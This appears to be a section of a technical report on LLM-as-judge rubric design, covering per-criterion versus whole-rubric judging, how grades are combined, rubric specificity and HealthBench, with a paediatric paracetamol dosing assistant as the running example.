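P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *d*))

In this description, a model that is better at maths is also better at everything else. The researchers then gave each model up to eight extra traits to represent strengths on particular kinds of question. If models specialised, these traits should have made their successes much easier to predict. The prediction error fell only from 0.27 to 0.24 (each ±0.02), even though the researchers had fitted the traits to the test questions.

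One exception was an older and more varied set of models, where choosing by the source of the question worked better than choosing by its difficulty. The researchers also accept that specialisation may matter when all the candidates are among the strongest models. In their own set, two models were nearly always enough, and even a router that knew the true difficulty of each question gained at most one point from having more models.

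The result probably applies only partly to judges. Nearly all of these questions had answers that a program could check, and a model that solves such problems well may still be too strict or too lenient when grading someone else's answer. Judges also seem to vary more from task to task. In Buckley and colleagues' tests, for example, the general model that was best on most tasks did badly on diagnostic reasoning. A team that wants a different model for one slice should therefore choose it by its measured gain on that slice rather than its reputation in the subject.

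The study also does not show whether it helps to give the same model different instructions, such as an emotional-support rubric that includes whether the reply told the parent when to get help.

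## Splitting by quality dimension

A rubric for the parent who feels awful about an early dose might have three criteria: the reply is accurate, it tells the parent when to get medical help, and it is kind. A team that splits by quality dimension gives each criterion its own judge. Every judge grades every answer, so the team has to combine several grades per answer into a single verdict.

In per-criterion judging, the team calls the same model once for each criterion, whereas in whole-rubric judging, one call returns a verdict on every criterion. Both can use identical criteria, so this split is easy to test on held-out answers.

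### Why separate the calls?

The paracetamol answer gives the right dose but omits the daily maximum and the syrup strength. A judge that grades accuracy and completeness in one call might first pass the answer on accuracy. That verdict is then in the model's context when it grades completeness, and may make the second grade more generous. This is the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in human ratings in 1920.

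*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites that research as a reason for judging criteria separately. It also cites a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, who reported that language models confuse one quality with another. For example, a judge might grade accuracy when the prompt asks about completeness. A separate call keeps the judge from seeing its accuracy verdict, but the judge still reads the same confidently worded answer, so the confusion may remain.

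*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models distinguish between criteria when each criterion has its own call. The study showed 25 models an image, a request and two answers, and asked which answer was better on one criterion at a time, such as completeness or clarity. The best judge, o4-mini, matched the human labels on every criterion for only 32.8% of open-ended requests and 53.2% of reasoning problems.

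Those figures sound worse than they are. Each request had about 3.3 criteria, and o4-mini judged 69.7% of individual criteria correctly for open-ended requests. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on only about 30% of requests, so the 32.8% mostly reflects ordinary errors on individual criteria.

It is a clearer sign of a halo when a judge prefers the same answer on every criterion but the human labels favour one answer on some criteria and the other answer on the rest. On open-ended requests with such conflicting labels, o4-mini did this 35% of the time, whereas independent errors across three criteria would produce about 21%. On reasoning problems, it did so 17% of the time against an expected 15%, which is little sign of a halo. Separate calls therefore seem to leave some halo on open-ended answers, although these were image tasks and the models date from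 2025.

Training a judge on overall preferences may make the problem worse. UnifiedReward, a judge trained this way, preferred the same answer on every criterion for 83.5% of the open-ended requests with conflicting labels, compared with 63.9% for the model it was trained from. Two other judges trained from the same model did slightly better than that model. A team that trains a dosing judge on pharmacists' overall verdicts should check whether the judge can still assess accuracy separately from completeness.

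GPT-5 was better at judging factual errors, getting 76% of comparisons right to GPT-4o's 66%, but GPT-4o was better at judging expressiveness, with 76% to GPT-5's 59%. Using a different model for each quality may therefore be more useful than using a different one for each topic.

### What separate calls can lose

When each judge's prompt contains only one criterion, the team may count the same mistake twice. If an answer gives the wrong daily maximum, the accuracy judge fails it, and the completeness judge may fail it too because the correct maximum is missing. A judge given the whole rubric can avoid this because the rubric shows that the accuracy criterion already covers the mistake. The team could list the other criteria in each prompt, but that brings back some of the risk of confusion.

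Separate calls also cost more, and each extra grade can introduce an error when the team combines the grades. Splitting is worthwhile only if the individual grades improve enough to outweigh the added cost and errors.

### The same criteria in one call or several

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the cleanest comparison. They used nine sets of items that people had already graded, including chemistry answers, health replies, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues. Three inexpensive 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each made about 5,000 judgements on single criteria. They then made the same judgements with the whole rubric in one call, without any change to the wording of the criteria.

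Accuracy did not clearly differ in 23 of the 27 combinations of judge and set. Whole-rubric judging was more accurate in two of the other four, both on the essays, by 5.9 percentage points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It was less accurate in the remaining two, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers and 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies.

None of these four differences strongly supports either method. On the essays, Luna had matched the human grade only 14% of the time and Gemini 30%, because both graded much too harshly. With the whole rubric they were slightly less harsh, but Luna got worse at grading cohesion while it improved on syntax and vocabulary. On the long answers and assistant replies, simple rules that ignored the content were right 68% and 60% of the time, which was about as good as the judges or better. Accuracy on those sets is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge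 evaluates content.

The health replies are the closest match to the dosing team's problem. No judge's accuracy on them changed by more than about half a point. But each reply had only about two criteria, so one verdict had little opportunity to influence another.

Switching methods changed 24% of Luna's individual verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Much of this was noise, because 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts changed when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the whole-rubric calls on a sample. A team comparing the two methods should first run the same judge twice to see how many verdicts change anyway.

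Per-criterion judging needed 4.9 times as many calls but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Rao and Callison-Burch think this is mainly because the judges write about every criterion with either method, and that text is a large part of the cost. Luna's ratio would have been about 2.4 without a discount for repeated text at the start of its prompts.

The results differed more between models in an experiment with older judges. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B grade school essays on traits such as organisation and word choice. They tried one call for all traits, separate calls, and separate calls with added context and three graded examples. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge and the human graders put the essays in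 the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These are the averages over 13 traits from three essay tasks:

| Judge | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls with context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Separate calls improved Llama's results but gave GPT-4o almost no gain. The context and examples helped GPT-4o but gave Llama no gain on average, so a team that tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

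In two of the essay tasks, agreement in the single call fell from the first trait in the list to the third, which was language quality. Agreement also fell between these traits in separate calls, by about two thirds as much, so most of the drop seems to come from the trait itself rather than its place in the list.

Separate calls made a much bigger difference on a test of instruction-following, in which the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether an output met each part of a request. Moving from one call to separate calls raised tau from 0.17 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and from 0.17 to 0.45 for Llama. In the single call, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". Separate calls are therefore worth trying early if a team's judge passes nearly every criterion in one call.

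Huynh and colleagues also asked both models for one overall score from 1 to 5. The tau between these scores and people's overall scores was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Llama, slightly higher than with the separate questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the tau for the separate questions measures agreement with people's answers to those questions, not with their overall scores. Still, a team that needs only one verdict may not need the separate questions.

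### Weaker models and longer lists

Separate calls may help weaker models more. Dev and colleagues tested this on 48 long answers about biology. Experts had written a checklist for each question, and the judges either used the whole list in one call or checked each item in its own call. The table shows how far the judges' scores were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

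| Judge | One call | One call per item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The three weaker judges improved and the two stronger ones got worse, so all five ended up with similar errors. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria at once. But with only 48 answers, the intervals for the two methods overlap for every judge, though only barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku. All five models are far behind current ones, and even the cheap models in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment may now be strong enough to handle many criteria at once.

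Research on search engines gives the idea some support. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) split the relevance of a passage into four criteria: how exactly it answers the query, whether it is on the same subject, how much of it is about the query, and whether it gives useful background. A model graded the passage from 0 to 3 on each criterion in a separate call, and a fifth call combined the grades. The paper tested whether the resulting labels produced the same ranking of search systems as human labels.

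Compared with UMBRELA, an established method that uses a single prompt, the split raised tau from 0.868 to 0.924 with a small model, FLAN-T5-large. Tau rose less with Llama-3-8B, from 0.931 to 0.952, and barely rose with Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.946 to 0.952. The pattern was different for another single prompt, which matched the split exactly on FLAN-T5-large but scored lower than the split on the larger models.

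The number of criteria may not explain the gain either. With Llama-3-8B, asking only the question about the subject gave a correlation of 0.955, as good as all four criteria together. A better question might therefore have helped as much as the split, which made that model about 5.4 times slower than UMBRELA. The high correlations are only for rankings of whole systems. On single passages, the split judge matched the human grade 39% of the time and was usually too lenient when it was wrong.

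Separate calls can probably help more with longer rubrics, but the evidence is thin. Some of the biology checklists had 22 items, and Dev and colleagues think item-by-item judging may work better for such lists. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the set with the most criteria had about ten per chatbot dialogue. On that set, judging the whole rubric at once did not change Luna's accuracy, lowered Gemini's by 2.6 points and raised DeepSeek's by 3.0. With only 25 dialogues, all of these results could be due to chance.

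### Criteria that can stand alone

A pharmacist can check the dose, the daily maximum and the syrup strength separately, but whether a parent could act on the answer tonight depends on all three together. Splitting that question into parts could lose what the team wanted to know.

This may explain one of the worst results for splitting. Dev and colleagues had a model break existing rubrics into a tree of smaller, weighted criteria. GPT-4.1's average error on school essays hardly changed, from 0.134 with the original rubric to 0.136 with the new one. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model carries out harmful requests, its error rose from 0.098 to 0.235, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 0.133 to 0.387.

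A grader can assess several qualities of an essay separately, but HarmBench measures something close to a single quality, which is whether the model did the harmful thing. The new rubric split this into nine smaller criteria. If a refusal can still earn points on some of them, its total score no longer shows that the model refused.

But the experiment changed more than the number of criteria. A model wrote the new criteria, and an algorithm chose their weights using 85 artificial answers. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted those answers too closely. The results therefore show that automatic rewriting can damage a good rubric, but not that a pharmacist's own criteria would work worse in separate calls.

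Checking items separately can also make scoring less accurate when experts wrote the checklist. On another of their benchmarks, AI agents tried to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's interface, and experts scored each attempt from 0 to 6. Checking the items one at a time raised the error for all five judges (for GPT-4.1, from 0.038 to 0.086). The intervals overlap, but if the increase is real, one possible reason is that the steps depend on each other. A judge that checks whether the agent submitted the order may need to know whether the agent had chosen the right sequence.

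### Breaking up the answer or the reference

A judge can also split its work within one call by listing the separate claims in a text and checking each one. If it lists only the claims in the answer it is grading, it can miss omissions. The paracetamol answer makes two claims, that the dose is 240 mg and that the parent can repeat it every four to six hours. Both are correct, so a judge that checks only those claims may pass the answer as complete. If the judge instead lists the claims in a pharmacist's reference answer, its list will include the daily maximum and the syrup strength, and it will find that both are missing.

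Zhang (2026) compared these approaches in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Each judge saw a question, a reference and an answer, and decided whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The table gives accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need multi-part answers.

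| What the judge does | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks up the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Uses a rubric without breaking up either text | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Breaks up the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Breaks up both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Breaking up the reference beat the ordinary rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points and used 28% to 29% more tokens. Breaking up the answer did worse than the ordinary rubric. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it broke up the answer, compared with 87% when it broke up the reference. In a smaller test, a prompt that broke up the answer but also asked about completeness still did worse than the rubric. Breaking up both used the most tokens and still did worse than breaking up the reference alone.

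The order changed on TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are common misconceptions, so checking an answer's claims is a sensible way to find the fault. Breaking up the answer was at least as accurate as the rubric for every judge. For Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested only with these two methods, accuracy was 97.5% when the answer was broken up and 94.5% with the rubric.

The ASQA figures overstate how well the reference method works. ASQA's complete answers were exact copies of the reference, and its incomplete ones contained half of the required parts, so the method performed almost the same check that had produced the labels. In a sample of 60 answers from all the datasets, Zhang relabelled nine ASQA answers as fully supported because they were correct, though not exhaustive. With the new labels, breaking up the answer ranked first for all three judges and breaking up the reference ranked last,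 although the differences were only one to four answers.

The same weakness appeared in a test with answers written by models, where the reference method accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers. Some of those answers probably did omit something, but a judge that rejects most of them would be of little use to a team that tolerates small omissions.

The dosing team must therefore first decide what counts as a good answer. If its pharmacists require the daily maximum and the syrup strength, breaking up the reference should catch omissions that the shared judge misses. If some of them pass answers without the syrup strength because the bottle states it, the team should remove that item from the reference or mark it as optional. Otherwise the judge will fail answers that the pharmacists accept.

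### Errors that separate calls leave in place

Separate calls can stop one verdict from influencing another, but neither they nor a panel can correct errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

Rao and Callison-Burch found how persistent such errors can be when they compared the LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. For the 84 grades on which Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges had given the same wrong grade 96.0% of the time with one criterion per call and 96.8% with the whole rubric. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time in both cases.

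Some of these may be disputes rather than errors. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. But the LLM judges also shared errors on items where the raters all agreed. Taking the median grade of several judges did not clearly beat the best single judge under either method.

A team can check for this problem by comparing the errors that per-criterion and whole-rubric judging make on its own data. If the two methods make errors on different answers, splitting the calls affects the results, and the team can choose the better method. If both pass the same bad answers, the team should change the information the judge gets, for example by stating the missing fact in the criterion.

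### From several grades to one verdict

The simplest way to combine grades is a weighted sum. With the earlier weights of 3 for the dose, 2 for the daily maximum and 1 for the syrup strength, an answer that got only the dose wrong would score 3/6, the same as the paracetamol answer. The wrong dose is dangerous and the paracetamol answer is only incomplete, but they score the same because points for one quality can make up for a failure on another.

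Equal weights can make this worse. On the instruction-following test, Huynh and colleagues ranked outputs by the share of questions answered "yes", so a trivial omission counted as much as a serious one. They think this may be one reason the separate questions did worse than a single overall score.

A stricter rule passes an answer only if it passes on every dimension. This prevents a kind tone from making up for a wrong dose, but the judges' errors accumulate. Suppose five judges each pass 95% of the answers that are good on their dimension and fail 70% of those that are bad, and their errors are independent. An answer that is good on all five dimensions would pass only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and an answer with one fault would fail 76% of the time (1 − 0.30 × 0.95⁴). Each judge has a Youden's J of 0.65 on its own dimension, but the combined verdict has a J of only 0.53.

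The team can reduce this loss by requiring a pass only on the criteria that matter most. For dosing, it could fail any answer with a wrong dose or an unsafe medicine and weight the other criteria. It could also send some cases to a pharmacist, such as answers that pass on accuracy but fail on completeness.

The same choice arises when a judge compares two answers. Suppose one answer about paracetamol gives every detail in four paragraphs, and another gives only the dose in one line. The first wins if completeness has 70% of the weight, and the second wins if conciseness does. A rubric that lists both qualities without ranking them doesn't determine a winner.

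LLM judges often pick a winner even when the criteria don't determine one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria, so the models didn't have to read the answers themselves. The instructions allowed a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, the judge had to report a tie or leave the case undecided. The instructions expressly banned majority voting.

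All six models handled every clear case and every tie correctly. But when each answer won on at least one criterion, the models picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers to exclude choices that depended only on which answer came first. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria, so the models were applying the majority rule that the instructions banned.

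When models could reason before answering, they broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge, also followed the rule when it read the answers itself, and picked no winner in any of 400 conflicts. Without instructions on how to handle conflicts, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had made.

A capable judge can therefore follow a rule for conflicts, but the team has to supply one. It is safest to have the judge return only the grades and a program combine them. The team can then see why each answer passed and change the weights without running the judge again.

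The rule for combining criteria doesn't need exact weights. Pan and colleagues tested several rules on 30,425 comparisons between chatbots, in which people had chosen a winner on each of four criteria and overall. Picking a chatbot only if it was worse on no criterion settled 78.0% of comparisons. Allowing each criterion any weight between 20% and 40% settled another 756, or 2.5% of the total, because any three criteria then have at least 60% of the weight and outweigh the fourth.

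The extra verdicts were less reliable, contradicting the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the original rule. In 238 of the 756 cases, safety was the only criterion that went against the verdict. When Pan and colleagues allowed safety a weight of up to 55%, the other three criteria no longer necessarily outweighed it, so the rule left those cases undecided and made 14 fewer errors. A dosing team could also protect accuracy by allowing safety a higher maximum weight.

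Even a good rule gives the wrong verdict if the grades are wrong. Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-sol on pairs of answers where four people agreed that different criteria favoured different answers. The judge was clearly told not to pick a winner in such cases, but it picked one in 16 of 45. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own grades, but those grades differed from the people's and showed no conflict.

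Human grades can cause the same trouble if they come from someone other than the person who makes the overall choice. In another test, Pan and colleagues applied the rule to human grades and compared the result with one person's overall choice. The rule contradicted that choice 0.6% of the time when the same person gave the grades, and 28.8% of the time when the grades were the average of three other people's. A good rule may therefore look like a bad one if one pharmacist grades accuracy and completeness and another gives the overall verdict. Each pharmacist should grade every dimension as well as the whole answer.

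## How specific a rubric should be

A team can grade dosing answers differently from billing answers without building a second judge, by keeping one model and one prompt template and changing the criteria inserted for each item.

### Four levels of detail

The parent of the 16 kg child asked how much paracetamol to give. A judge could grade the reply with any of these instructions:

| Level | Applies to | What the judge receives |
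|---|---|---|
| No rubric | Every question | Score this answer from 1 to 10. |
| General dimension | Every question | The answer is complete. |
| Cluster criterion | All questions about children's doses | The answer gives the dose, how often to repeat it and the most the child can have in 24 hours. |
| Question criterion | This question | The answer gives 240 mg per dose and at most four doses, or 960 mg, in 24 hours. |

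The reply "240 mg, every four to six hours" could pass the general criterion, because the judge has to decide what "complete" means. It fails the cluster criterion, which requires the daily maximum. A reply that gave 320 mg and a daily maximum would pass the cluster criterion as worded, and only the question criterion would catch the wrong dose. Adding a formula to the cluster criterion would solve much of this problem. If it says 15 mg per kilogram, the judge can work out 240 mg for this child and a different dose for the next one.

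Someone has to write question-specific criteria in advance, so they suit a fixed test set better than live traffic. Criteria written for a cluster of questions also work on new questions, but the team needs a router to assign each new question to a cluster.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses both cluster and question criteria. According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, the benchmark has 5,000 health conversations in seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, and physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for grading the answers. The judge checks each criterion in a separate call, and an answer that meets it gains or loses up to 10 points.

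Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give the example of an answer that loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. They used HealthBench to grade Google's AI summaries of search results. Where the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim in advance, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. If the criterion only required accuracy, the judge would have to spot such claims unaided.

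HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations and describe behaviour that physicians broadly agreed was important. OpenAI used these to check its grader, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion, usually two for each case. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians' judgements was 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, and 0.681 for the physicians against each other.

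The overall figure doesn't show the differences between themes, which account for the wide range of agreement between physicians mentioned earlier. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about asking the user for more context and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, but only 19.2% of those about hedging. The grader's accuracy on emergencies could be far from 0.709.

A bigger limitation is that the check covers only the consensus criteria. It doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 applies criteria written for a single conversation, and a judge can be strict on one kind of criterion and lenient on the other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), researchers graded answers from gpt-oss-120b with Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1. Gemma had done slightly better than the physicians on the same check, with a macro-F1 of 0.698 against 0.672. The scores it gave were 6.4 percentage points lower than OpenAI's published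 scores on the consensus criteria, but 6.9 points higher on the full test and 11.6 points higher on its 1,000 hardest conversations. The two sets of scores came from separate runs of gpt-oss-120b, but the researchers attribute the gap to the grader. They had no physician grades on the conversation-specific criteria to show which grader was right. A team that uses both kinds of criteria should check its judge on each.

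Specific criteria don't seem to remove disagreement among experts either. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians per case judged whether an answer met each of the case's criteria. They agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.512. On the original HealthBench consensus criteria, physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, though the language and the cases differ too much for a close comparison.

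Part of the disagreement comes from the user's question. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. If a parent hasn't mentioned a child's weight, two pharmacists may disagree about a reply that guesses it, however exact the criterion for the dose. The team can add a criterion that the reply asks for the weight. Differences between the 34 criteria the physicians applied explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. But physicians had already agreed on all 34 criteria, so this doesn't show that vague criteria would work as well.

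### Comparing the four levels

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared the four levels on HealthBench questions. The judges, Qwen models of several sizes, had to prefer a good answer to a bad one. Physicians had written the good answers for HealthBench. To make the bad ones, Dhole and Agichtein gave another Qwen model each question and the rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to follow those rubrics.

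Without a rubric, the judge gave each answer a single score. With a rubric, it checked one criterion at a time and added up the points. The general level had five criteria: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. The cluster level had 37 criteria, each shared by many questions. The finest level used the physicians' criteria for each individual question.

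Across judge sizes, question criteria gave the highest accuracy. Cluster criteria also beat having no rubric. The coarser criteria often produced ties because the judges marked both answers as meeting them.

The experiment probably makes question criteria look more useful than they would be for dosing. The bad answers followed instructions meant for other questions, so criteria written for the right question could easily expose them. A real assistant's bad answers are often nearly right, like the one that omits the daily maximum. Some of the advantage may also come from having more criteria, since five yes-or-no verdicts allow few different totals and so produce many ties. The good answers also weren't very good, earning about 37% of the available points when a small Qwen judge graded them on the physicians' own criteria.

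Expert grades provide some evidence that having a rubric helps at all. *iRULER* (2026) found that an LLM judge's total essay scores agreed more closely with expert scores when the judge used a rubric (weighted kappa of 0.88) than when it didn't (0.76). However, only two writing tutors supplied the expert scores, and the comparison doesn't separate cluster criteria from question criteria.

### Rubrics written by a model

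If a model could write good criteria for each question, a team could use them on live traffic. Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions, then used each rubric to grade the physician-written answer. The table compares the resulting scores with those from the physicians' rubrics.

| How the rubric was written | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | Average score |
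|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| With 20 random physician rubrics as examples | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| With 20 rubrics from similar questions | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| By the model after fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| By physicians | 1 | 0.37 |

RubricRAG, which retrieves rubrics from similar questions, worked best, but a correlation of 0.55 is still far from making the rubrics interchangeable. The model alone missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, as measured by similarity in wording or meaning, and retrieval reduced this to 41%.

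Dhole and Agichtein attribute the weakness of the unaided rubrics to generic criteria, but an example in the paper has a simpler fault, which is that the criteria that subtract points describe good behaviour. The user is in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The model's rubric has five criteria that add a total of 17 points and five that subtract a total of 17. One of those takes away 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". A judge that applied this rubric literally would score a perfect answer at zero. If many of the rubrics have this fault, it would help explain why the average score was below zero.

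In the example, retrieval fixed most of these reversed criteria but introduced repetition. Three criteria reward transferring the patient or penalise leaving it out, so an answer that omits the transfer scores 30 points lower.

The physicians' rubric contains knowledge that the model's rubrics lack. It subtracts 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could never perform on herself, even if they would be correct for a midwife. But it also seems to contradict itself, because an answer that suggests light pressure during prolonged labour could gain 7 points under one criterion and lose 10 under another. A second physician should therefore test an expert's rubric on a few answers before a judge uses it.

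### Judges that keep to their own standards

A judge may not follow a rubric that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges that had to decide whether users' requests were safe. Removing the safety definition from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, so the judges had probably been relying on their own idea of safety even when the prompt defined it.

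The researchers then changed the definition. In one version, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. In another, even neutral questions about sensitive subjects counted as unsafe. On requests in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the judges' verdicts, but only about 5% changed.

Most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar definition when it didn't conflict with their training. When the definition said that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them classified sports-related items correctly. But some, including the Claude models, still misclassified 15% to 45% of the items that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport.

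Alloula and colleagues kept the categories the same but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", and the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new definitions. A dosing team could try numbered labels if its service has an unusual rule, for example that any answer about a baby under three months must send the parent to a doctor and give no dose. The judge might pass an answer that gives a correct dose for such a baby because it looks like good advice. Asking for class 1 or class 2 could make the judge more likely to apply the rule.

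Companies train their models heavily on safety, so judges may be more flexible about dosing than about safety. The models are also at least a generation old. GPT-6.1-sol followed Pan and colleagues' unusual rule for conflicting criteria in all 400 cases, although that rule didn't conflict with any safety training.

Adding facts had better results. When requests contained slang or events from after July 2024, briefly explaining them raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. Explaining regional terms, which most of the judges probably already knew, did not consistently help. So it is worth adding a dose limit that changed last month to the rubric, but probably not a definition of paracetamol.

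### Clearer wording without expert labels

When several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. One possible fix is to have a model rewrite the criterion until they agree, which needs no expert labels. Han and Kim (2026) tried this in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using five judges on news summaries, HealthBench answers and chatbot dialogues. They broke most of the rubrics into clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human grades.

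On the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Their agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, fell from 0.501 to 0.494, well within chance variation. Rewriting the same number of other clauses hardly affected agreement among the judges, but tau was slightly higher, at 0.516.

On HealthBench, rewriting criteria did not bring the judges closer to each other or to the physicians. Macro-F1 fell from 0.681 to 0.659, a drop that could be chance after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the items. The prompt template seems to have mattered more. Macro-F1 was 0.619 with the same criteria in HealthBench's official template.

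An editor without expert grades has to guess what the experts meant. Suppose a criterion requires that the answer "lets the parent measure the dose", and the judges disagree about whether the answer must state the syrup's strength. The editor rewrites the criterion to say that it must, and the judges now agree. But if the experts, who are pharmacists, are happy for the parent to read the strength off the bottle, all the judges are now wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then a few human labels to decide how to rewrite them.

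Adding domain knowledge can also change how much judges agree, but that change doesn't show whether they have become more accurate. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three judges write down relevant knowledge about a writing task and their own likely biases before producing a rubric. The correlation between judges rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, and fell by 0.06 in literature. Song and colleagues think that knowledge makes judges agree more in fields with settled standards and reveals real differences of taste elsewhere.

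That is plausible, but the figures are shaky. Each field had only 12 to 19 tasks, and agreement fell by no more than 0.06 in any field with a reported result, yet overall agreement fell by about 0.18 at the same setting. Different rubrics may account for much of the overall fall. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation was about 0.24, and simply giving the judges the same five dimension names raised it to about 0.62. The study has no human grades, so it can't show which verdicts were better.

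One of its examples does show how knowledge can help. A pitch for a tutoring company in China ignored a 2021 ban on the company's whole business. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9. When the judges first had to recall the relevant rules, Claude's score dropped to 6.5, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9. A pharmacist who writes the dose limit into the criterion doesn't have to rely on each judge to remember it or to see that it matters.

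### Detail worth adding

The most useful detail tells the judge what to look for in the answer. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs a rubric-writing model to require that an answer "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" rather than "mentions the creatinine value". For dosing, "says to give no more than four doses in 24 hours" is better than "covers safe use". Zheng and colleagues list missing emergency warnings as a common failure in answers about medication safety, so a criterion should name the signs that mean a parent should go to hospital.

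This fits the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that judges came closest to human raters on the quality that raters could verify. When experts in law and finance wrote the criteria, the best judges that Akyürek and colleagues tested agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

Grading each criterion as met or unmet also seems to work better than giving partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, the macro-F1 between LLM judges and people was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that gap exists because three grades are harder to match than two. A team that wants partial credit can split a criterion into two, such as one for stating the dose and one for stating the daily maximum.

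Examples show the judge which answers the experts accept and which they reject. In the essay experiment by Huynh and colleagues, adding context and graded examples improved GPT-4o's agreement with human graders, but did not improve Llama's on average. The best examples for a dosing rubric are probably borderline answers, such as the paracetamol answer without the syrup strength, along with the pharmacists' verdict and reason. The examples must come from the labels set aside for building the judge.

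Experts also follow conventions they don't think to write down. A pharmacist may accept a dose rounded to what an oral syringe can measure, but fail an answer that gives 237.5 mg with no advice on rounding. The team can find such conventions by asking two pharmacists to explain verdicts that surprised the rubric's author. Each explanation can become part of a cluster criterion.

Negative wording causes errors unrelated to medicine. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer doesn't ask the user for more information. In a trial by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. For a dangerous answer, it is safer to describe the fault directly, as in "recommends more than four doses in 24 hours", and subtract points when the judge finds it.

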